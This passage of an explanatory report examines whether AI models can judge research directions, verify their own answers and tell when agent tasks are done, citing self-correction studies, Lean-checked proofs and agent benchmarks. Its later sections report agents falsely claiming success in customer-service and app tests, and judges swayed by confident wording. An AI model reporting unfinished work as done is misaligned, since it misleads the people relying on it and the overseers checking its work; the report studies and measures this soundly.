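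### Does having a score explain the difference?

These results suggest that models choose work well when they can measure their progress with a score, and worse when somebody has to judge whether a result is worth having. A difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two agent experiments, because the agents that failed ran the newer version of Claude Opus.

Wen and colleagues also found nearly direct support for this, though only in preliminary runs. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than when they developed ideas as they went along. Many ideas that sounded reasonable didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing on them. The agents' success seems to have depended heavily on trying things that needed little computing, looking at the results and changing course. Kanke's agents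 had to rank their experiments before seeing any results, and their rankings added little.

However, the two agent experiments differed in more than the score. Wen and colleagues used nine agents with different starting directions and measured success by how much of the gap they recovered. Kirgis and colleagues ran one main agent per question and expected a paper good enough for a top conference. The 97% method might have failed that test too. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same question, with a score for some and only written reviews for the others.

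In the alarm project, the agent also had measurements to work with, but it decided badly which one mattered. On a standard measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, its recommended alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real changes. The agent could have tried to raise the score on real changes, but it did most of its work on artificial data and tested real changes only near the end.

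Models seem to choose approaches well when a person has already picked a score that measures most of what that person wants. Even then, someone may have to check that a higher score still means a better result, as the shortcut on the maths questions shows.

### Is research judgement just another skill to train?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Its main evidence is the rise from 51% to 64%.

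Researchers have trained language models to make a narrow form of this judgement. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model reads a research goal and two ideas, then predicts which idea will do better on a benchmark. After training on such comparisons, models with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, outperformed leading models. The task suits training because each comparison has a right answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) points out that anyone can find that answer by carrying out both ideas.

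AI might also make progress without much taste. In Anthropic's view, most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and brilliant new ideas are rare. Anthropic suggests that if experiments are quick and cheap enough, agents could try so many that they find what a researcher with excellent taste would have picked at once. This seems plausible for problems like weak-to-strong training, where a test run takes less than two hours. It is much less plausible when one experiment takes months or costs millions of dollars, because somebody has to pick a good experiment before seeing any results.

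Those who expect people to keep choosing the work for longer often cite a shortage of training data. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that nobody really knows how to train for taste, because evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and slow to arrive. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

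Much of this disagreement is about whether judgement learned on quick, measurable choices carries over to slow ones that are hard to measure. The trained forecasters did reasonably well outside the field they had learned from, but they were still predicting results on benchmarks that somebody had already decided were worth improving. Anthropic has since had Claude work on reducing failures such as deception, again using public benchmarks to measure progress. When introducing this work, Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

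Even a model with excellent foresight would need to know what people want. Suppose an agent could predict exactly how much each of the twenty improvements would add to the bicycle shop's profits. The owner might still fix the discount first because it is unfair to customers who pay full price, or turn down the most profitable change because she doesn't want a bigger business. The agent might learn her preferences from her past decisions, but it would need some way to find out if those preferences changed.

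## Can a language model tell whether its own answer is right?

The bicycle shop's best first improvement depends on what the owner wants, but many smaller questions have answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a customer with a 20% discount code and a 10% loyalty discount buys a $100 wheel. The owner applies the second discount to the price left after the first, so the customer should pay $72. A model may make a slip and write $75, or it may add the two percentages together and get $70.

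If the model checks its answer by redoing the calculation, it will probably catch the slip. It probably won't catch the other mistake, because it will add the percentages again and still get $70. *S²R* (2025), a paper on teaching models to check and correct themselves, found that existing models tend to check this way, by solving the problem again and seeing whether the two answers match.

In self-verification, the model that produced a result also judges it, with no outside source of truth. Reliable self-verification matters a lot for full automation because, without it, someone or something else has to decide which of the model's answers to use.

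### Why checking should be easier than solving

Some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Suppose someone has to colour a map of 20 regions with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are about 3.5 billion ways to colour it, and finding one that works may take a long search. Checking a finished map takes at most 54 comparisons, one for each border. Problems whose solutions are easy to check in this sense belong to a class called NP. Many people expected language models to benefit from the same difference between solving and checking.

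However, a model benefits only if it carries out the easy check. A short program will compare all 54 pairs of regions, but a language model may write something that only resembles a check, missing a pair or inventing a border. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that if a model mostly retrieves something close to what it has seen before, the theoretical difficulty of a task should have little to do with how well the model performs.

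Other questions have no easy check. If a model misremembers the year a company was founded, it can check its answer only against the same memory. A long proof is easier to check than the year but harder than the map. A reader can go through it line by line, but may need nearly as much skill to notice a bad step as to avoid making one.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

A checker can go wrong by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right before any check, *a* the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The formula is then the same as the one for an agent's useful offers of help, with new letters:

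share of accepted answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers, or 36. If it accepts only 10% of the 60 wrong answers, 6 of them pass, and 86% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 48 of them pass, and only 43% of the accepted answers are right, which is hardly better than the 40% from accepting everything.

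The table also includes harder questions, where the model is right only 5% of the time. The checker accepts 90% of right answers throughout.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if 40% were right to begin with | Accepted answers that are right, if 5% were right to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 86% | 32% |
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 80% | 43% | 6% |
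| 90% | 40% | 5% |

In the last row, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. A model that repeats its misunderstandings when it checks is close to this row on the questions it misunderstands, even if it catches nearly all of its careless mistakes. In the right-hand column, even a checker that accepts only 10% of wrong answers accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

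### Self-correction in 2023

Early papers on self-correction reported that models could improve their own answers by reviewing them, sometimes by a lot. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on help that a model wouldn't normally have.

In the earlier experiments, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model kept every right answer and got another try at every wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has only five options, so replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the other four, with two tries per question, would have raised the score to about 88%.

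Huang and colleagues then removed the help. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again based on its review, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5's score on the same questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Every model they tested did worse on both sets after reviewing its work. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the maths problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

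The 34-point fall probably reflects the instructions as much as the model's judgement. Asking a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible enough to switch to. More neutral wording made the fall smaller for some models but didn't produce an improvement.

Having several copies of a model debate an answer worked better than using a single answer, but taking the most common of several separate answers was simpler and worked better still. With nine responses in total for each method, debate scored 83.0% on the maths problems and taking the most common answer scored 88.2%.

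### An outside checker

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a short program can check with certainty. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring is the map problem described above. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and objects disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 examples of each puzzle and could revise each answer for up to 15 rounds.

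| Puzzle | One answer, no check | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "right" or "wrong" | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

GPT-4's own checks made its results worse on three of the four puzzles, while the program's checks improved its results on all four. In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism and was given the same question again until the program accepted an answer. This worked about as well as telling it that its last attempt was wrong. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the details of the feedback matter much less than having a reliable checker. This fits three of the puzzles, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 reached 87% when the program also named the first mistake in each plan.

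When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, its main fault was that it rejected almost all of them. It accepted only 5 of the 118 correct colourings, along with 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Only 17% of the colourings it accepted were right, compared with 24% of all the colourings it saw, so a colouring it accepted was slightly less likely to be right than one picked at random. It did much better on the Game of 24, where about 72% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 25% of all the answers. Even there, it sometimes worked out correctly that an expression came to 24 and then marked it as wrong.

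GPT-4 is now a very old model, so these numbers don't describe current systems. The experiment is still useful because it separates the ability to produce a right answer from the ability to recognise one. GPT-4 could often produce a right colouring in 15 attempts, but it couldn't tell which one was right.

### What reasoning models changed

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers train them on problems with known answers and reward them when the final answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that this took models from poor results on hard maths competitions to nearly perfect ones in a year. A model that gets more answers right has fewer mistakes to catch, and a reasoning model can also notice a problem with a step and go back before it answers.

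But this training rewards only the answer, so a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues found that models trained this way often accept incorrect proofs, even ones with obvious gaps. When they asked their own model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found faults. This is the opposite of the error made by the 2023 GPT-4, which was too ready to reject its own colourings.

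*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult maths, compared how three models judged their own work and each other's. Claude Sonnet 4 called nearly everything correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct responses but 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it missed errors most often in its own work. GPT-5 did better. It too missed errors most often in Gemini's work, and it caught its own more often.

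Gemini's errors may have been hard for anyone to spot, so its trouble with them doesn't prove that it favoured its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this problem, though with questions about medical images rather than maths. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and with no indication of which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how readily each model approves answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are.

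All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, those ratios would mean that it accepted between 70% and 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own. This is probably because whatever led a model to misread an image the first time led it to misread the image again. A preference for their own answers can't explain the effect, since the models had no information about whose answers they were judging.

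Reasoning models show some signs of recognising when they don't have an answer. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. In an interview with Scientific American, two members of the OpenAI team presented this as a major step, because earlier models would usually have made something up. This is only one problem, but a model that checks its work well should decline to answer when its attempt fails.

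### Picking the right answer out of eight

Another way to measure self-verification is to have a model answer the same question several times and then choose its best answer. Jain did this in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, produced eight answers to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Every correct AIME answer is a whole number, so a program can grade the models' answers exactly.

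GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was right for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right answer for only 36 (41.9%). So it discarded right answers to 11 problems.

Jain also reports how much of the possible gain from taking eight samples each model captured by choosing among its own answers. GPT-5.4-mini captured 36% and Gemini-3.5-flash captured 43%. If the gain is measured from the accuracy of a single answer, that accuracy must have been about 35% for GPT-5.4-mini. The model's own choice raised its score to 42%, and a perfect choice would have raised it to 55%. Both models are clearly better than chance at recognising a right answer, but much worse than a program that knows the answer.

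Majority voting worked well on the school maths problems in 2023, but it didn't solve the problem here. It relies on the right answer being more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gets a hard problem right once in eight tries, and two of its wrong answers agree, a wrong answer wins the vote.

Jain claims that the gap between producing right answers and picking them widens as models become more capable, but the evidence is a comparison of two models from different companies, both small versions of larger ones. The model that solved more problems had the larger gap. The gap can also widen without the model getting any worse at picking. A model that picks correctly on three quarters of the problems it can solve will miss 10 if it can solve 40, and 15 if it can solve 60.

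Jain then had the other company's model choose. A stronger outside model raised the score by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, these are changes of three and two problems, which could easily be chance. A checker plausibly has to be about as capable as the model it checks, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

### Training a model to check

The models in these experiments had mostly learned to solve problems, and their developers hadn't necessarily trained them to judge solutions. Shao and colleagues tried to train both abilities. They began with 17,503 competition problems that call for a proof, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the results. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. They then trained a model to predict these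 scores, with

reward = 1 − |predicted score − mathematicians' score|

Under this reward, a checker that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the faults in a critique were real, and made the checker's reward depend on that judgment too. The second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, though a checker trained on these ratings might be expected to score well on them.

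The next step was to make the model that writes proofs assess them honestly. It had to follow each proof with its own assessment, and (leaving aside a requirement about format) it earned

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the assessment

If the proof has a fatal error and the model rates it as perfect, the model scores 0. If it correctly describes the error, it scores 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing errors before it answers, and if it can't fix them, reporting them still raises its score.

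For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote proofs and checked them itself. It started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write improved versions. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own attempt.

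This is good evidence that poor self-verification isn't a permanent feature of language models. The model had no access to the answers when it checked its work, and people confirmed its verdicts afterwards. Its training data did include scores from mathematicians, but in the last two rounds of training Shao and colleagues replaced these with scores that their models produced by repeated checking. They report that, in spot checks, the models' scores agreed well with the experts' judgements.

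Checking a proof 64 times helps only if the checks don't all miss the same errors. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of missing a particular error. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is almost zero. But if the model misunderstands something in the same way every time, all 64 checks will miss an error caused by that misunderstanding. Requiring a proof to pass every check also rejects more correct proofs. A correct proof that passes each independent check 99% of the time has only a 53% chance of passing all 64.

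Smaller models can also learn to check their own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that the skill carried over to solutions from other models. The trained models also used less text to solve a problem, apparently because they checked when something looked wrong instead of checking routinely.

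All of this training used problems where people can agree on whether a solution is correct. A model can learn from thousands of graded proofs that a certain kind of step is invalid. It is less clear what a model could learn from in the same way to judge a market forecast or a plan to reorganise the shop, since the owner might not know for a year whether it was right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

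In mathematics, we can avoid relying on the model's judgement by using Lean, a programming language for writing statements and their proofs in complete detail. A computer then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. A language model can write the Lean proof, but its confidence doesn't affect the result. In the formula above, *b* falls almost to zero, so nearly every accepted proof is right, even if most of the model's attempts fail.

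A model's ability to check its own answers matters most for research problems, which have no answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten such problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. By August, the company had started to supply machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a Lean proof for each one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

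On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, with some success claimed on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of the 372 problems with a complete Lean proof at 42%, which leaves more than 200 without one. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to release more formal proofs as it obtains them. It warns that some of the unformalised results could contain mistakes, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

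Mathematicians started to find errors almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after release. It also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements and citations. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is low for such difficult work, but that figure includes only the errors that readers found in the first few days, and hundreds of long manuscripts take much longer than that to read.

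Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. If 95% of those were right, about eleven problems would still have a false solution, and a reader couldn't identify them by how confident the text sounds. Errors can also spread from one result to another. One of the most important results, a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

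### Whether the computer checked the right statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to make sure that this is the statement people care about. Suppose a model proves that the bicycle shop's software never applies a discount code to the same order twice, but its formal definition counts each visit to the payment page as a new order. The proof would be correct, yet a customer who left the page and came back would still get the discount twice on one purchase.

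When Leech and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's release four days after it came out, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems. Confirming this is much less work than checking the proofs. One of the biggest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the spacing of prime numbers. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is only nine lines and uses a standard definition from a shared library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. An outside check has also reproduced the result.

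The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution: the Lean proof didn't correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the computer check of the Lean proof doesn't establish whether the paper's argument is sound.

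At the end of October, OpenAI claimed another major result, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company hasn't published it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

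## Do agents know when a long task is finished?

An agent's work is often harder to review all at once than a proof. A mathematician can read a proof before anyone relies on it, but an agent changes files, orders and accounts as it goes. Even repairing the discount in the bicycle shop takes several steps. Each relies on earlier ones, and some, such as an email to a customer, are hard to undo. When the agent stops, the owner usually learns how the job went from the agent's own report.

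### How an agent stops

In a simple scaffold, the model decides when to stop. The loop continues as long as the model calls tools, and ends when the model writes a closing message instead or gives a command that submits the work. Because the model is judging whether its own work is done, this decision has the weaknesses of self-verification. The agent may stop before the job is finished, or carry on too long and break something that already worked.

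A developer can make stopping depend on a test instead. Whenever the model tries to finish, the scaffold runs the shop's test suite and sends any errors back to the model to fix. This works well if the tests cover what the owner wants, but no such test suite exists for a floor plan or an advertisement. For work like that, a second model can act as a critic, comparing the result with the request and sending it back until it finds nothing more to criticise.

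Most scaffolds also limit the time, steps or money an agent can use. An agent that reaches the limit may leave no report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 8,190 published runs on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated email, shopping and payment apps. In 3,120 of them, the agent stopped without recording whether it had done the task.

The design of the scaffold can also affect whether an agent ever reports failure. An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Under two of the four scaffolds, agents wrote "success" all 2,602 times they finished, whether or not they had completed the task, so their reports showed only that they had stopped.

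### How errors add up

Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the job succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Now suppose the agent checks each step and fixes four out of five errors. Its error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the job succeeds 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time.

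More generally, let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *c* the share of errors that the checks catch and the agent repairs, and *n* the number of steps. Then

chance that the whole job succeeds = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The table keeps the error rate before checking at 5%.

| Steps in the job | No checks | Checks catch 4 errors in 5 | Checks catch 49 errors in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
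| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The better set of checks raises the chance of success by less than five percentage points on a job of five steps, but from 37% to 90% on a job of 100 steps.

Real errors are often not independent, though. Suppose the agent misreads the discount rule in 5% of jobs and therefore gets all 20 steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 95%. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but the whole job now succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. Checking also helps less, because the agent would probably repeat the misreading when it checked.

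The formula also assumes that a single uncaught error ruins the job for good. But an agent that runs the shop's tests at step 18 may find a mistake it made at step 4 and fix it. This is one reason not to predict an agent's success from the length of a job alone. When the Center for AI Safety tested agents on freelance projects, they did no worse on those that had taken people longer. However, hours of human work only roughly indicate how many steps an agent needs, and the projects range from digital art to transcribing music, so some short ones may be difficult for other reasons.

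### Claims that don't match the records

A false success is an agent's report that a task is complete when it is not. It is worse than an admitted failure because the person relying on the agent has no reason to look for the unfinished work. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has changed her booking and refunded the difference when the airline's database contains no refund, and she may not find out for weeks.

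Advani measured how often this happens in tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using tools to change bookings, orders or accounts. A program then checks whether the system ended up in the correct state. Advani took 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and looked at the agent's closing message in the 1,730 that failed.

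To sort so many messages, Advani searched them for phrases an agent uses to claim success, such as "successfully", or to admit failure, such as "I cannot". This sorting was correct for 91.5% of the 200 messages that were also labeled by people. By this method, 616 of the failed runs, or 36%, were false successes. In another 753, the agent admitted that it hadn't finished, handed the customer over to a person or asked whether to go ahead. The remaining 361 were unclear.

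A customer doesn't know which runs failed, so the share of all success claims that are false matters more to her than the share of failed runs that end in a false claim. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the agents' claims were false. At that rate, if a company's agents reported completing 10,000 customers' requests, about 700 of those customers would wrongly think their requests had been dealt with.

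GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview did so in 79%, even though it is a reasoning model. When the Qwen model falsely claimed success, its reasoning was on average more than twice as long as that of the other models. Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, when it could have checked whether it had.

The setting mattered even more. False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer can check independently whether the agent's changes have worked. If this holds elsewhere, letting customers check would be an easy remedy, since many real customers can also look at their own accounts. Advani is rightly cautious, because only one of the three settings worked this way and it may also differ from the others in other ways.

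On AppWorld, Advani used only the two scaffolds under which agents sometimes reported failure. In 75.8% of the failed runs where the agent recorded a result, it recorded "success". Advani's counts imply that about 71% of "success" reports under those scaffolds were false. These agents used GPT-4o and other models from around 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the way the agents failed is still informative. Those that falsely reported success had often read a lot of information, such as a list of payments, and then finished without changing anything. Agents also falsely reported success more often on easy tasks than on hard ones.

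### Why other models believed the claims

A company could ask another model to read each conversation and judge whether the agent had done the job. Advani tried this with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, under several sets of instructions. Each judge's score, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

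The highest score any judge reached was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. With the message left in, it scored 0.58. Giving it the list of actions the agent should have taken, which the agent never saw, raised this score only to 0.63. The judge then had the information it needed to compare the agent's actions with the list, but mostly failed to use it.

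According to Advani, the judges took confident language as evidence of success. They rated conversations containing phrases such as "your refund has been processed" as much more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But real and false successes both tend to end with a confident message, so the message doesn't help distinguish them.

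Simple detectors trained by Advani did better. They count words and two-word phrases in a transcript and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training, and the best takes about a thousandth of a second per conversation. A detector trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest detector's score back to 0.83.

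Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of conversations for human review, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of conversations in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of conversations can catch at most 22% of the false successes. The detector still has a clear lead on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes in this way.

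The detector's score of 0.95 on AppWorld should be read more cautiously, because the data included no successful runs. The detector learned to tell whether a failing agent would claim success or admit failure. A company would want to know whether an agent that claims success has succeeded, which is a different problem. The judges' poor scores on AppWorld have the same limitation.

Detectors of this kind pick up patterns in the text that often go with failure, but they don't look at the database. At the 10% setting, half of the conversations they flag are false alarms. Advani therefore suggests using them to choose which cases people should review, and comparing the agent's claims directly with the records when mistakes would be serious. This comparison is easy in a benchmark because the designers have written down what the database should contain at the end, but for an unusual request in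 the shop, somebody would have to work that out first.

### A critic for finished files

Many freelance projects leave no database record that could show whether the work is done. The Center for AI Safety noticed that the agents in its freelance test tended to be too optimistic about their work and rarely examined it critically, so it added the separate critic. The center reports that the critic improved the results and helped the agents make better use of a larger budget, but it doesn't give the size of the effect.

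Human evaluators still rejected more than 80% of the finished projects. The center had set the budgets to keep too many projects from running out of money, so the critic had presumably approved a lot of work that people then rejected. A critic can help an agent improve its work without reliably detecting when the work is good enough.

The center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge, an agent built on a leading model. The judge opened both the AI's files and the professional's in the proper applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted one overall threshold until the judge's acceptance rate for four earlier AI systems was about the same as the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. They then used the same threshold on two newer models.

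| Model | Projects human evaluators accepted | Projects the automated judge accepted | Highest possible share of the judge's acceptances that people shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even if the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, those projects would make up 6.25 of every 17.9 it accepted, so at least 65% of its acceptances were wrong by the human standard. The threshold made the judge's overall acceptance rate match the human rate on the earlier systems, but this didn't guarantee that it accepted the right projects, or that the rates would still match for models whose work looked better.

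The judge did rank the models much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its rankings could help a developer see which of two agents is better, but they don't show a client whether the files she received are usable.

One project shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on an old plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but made it with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was a set of malformed shapes without surface detail. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry. The center argues that current agents are weak at operating such software, so a judge built on one has much the same weaknesses as the agents it judges.

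This could make a critic risky as a stopping rule. An agent that revises its work until a critic accepts it has an incentive to improve whatever the critic evaluates. If the critic evaluates mainly pictures, more rounds of revision may improve the pictures but leave the 3D model unchanged.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Software has better outside checks than most work, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test. In the bicycle shop, an agent could fix the discount by copying the whole calculation into a second file. Every test would pass, but the next programmer to change the shipping costs would have to find and edit both copies.

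METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its code changes, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could use as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

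This was a small study, and METR's staff don't run either project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) put the question to maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, most of them small. A program grades solutions by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

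The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem.

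The agents were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises the work after comments from a maintainer. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the standard. However, METR also told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking tests, which favored the agents.

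Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to confirm one particular repair, so it may reject a different repair that works equally well. Among changes that had failed the tests, METR found a valid solution to only one of 27 problems. At least in METR's sample, accepting bad code was a much bigger problem than rejecting good code.

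A database check has similar gaps. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that in an earlier version of the customer-service test, agents broke a rule in 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes. An agent might, for instance, skip a required identity check and still give the right customer the right refund.

### Results on newer models

The most recent model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a maintainer would accept code written by later models. Their company, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects and listed what they would require of a solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements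 it meets and how important they are.

On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, so its low score mostly reflects the choice of difficult tasks. An acceptable solution can still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept. Programs and language models, rather than maintainers, applied the maintainers' criteria to each solution, and the language models handled the questions of quality that are hardest to settle. Both models already have successors, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark.

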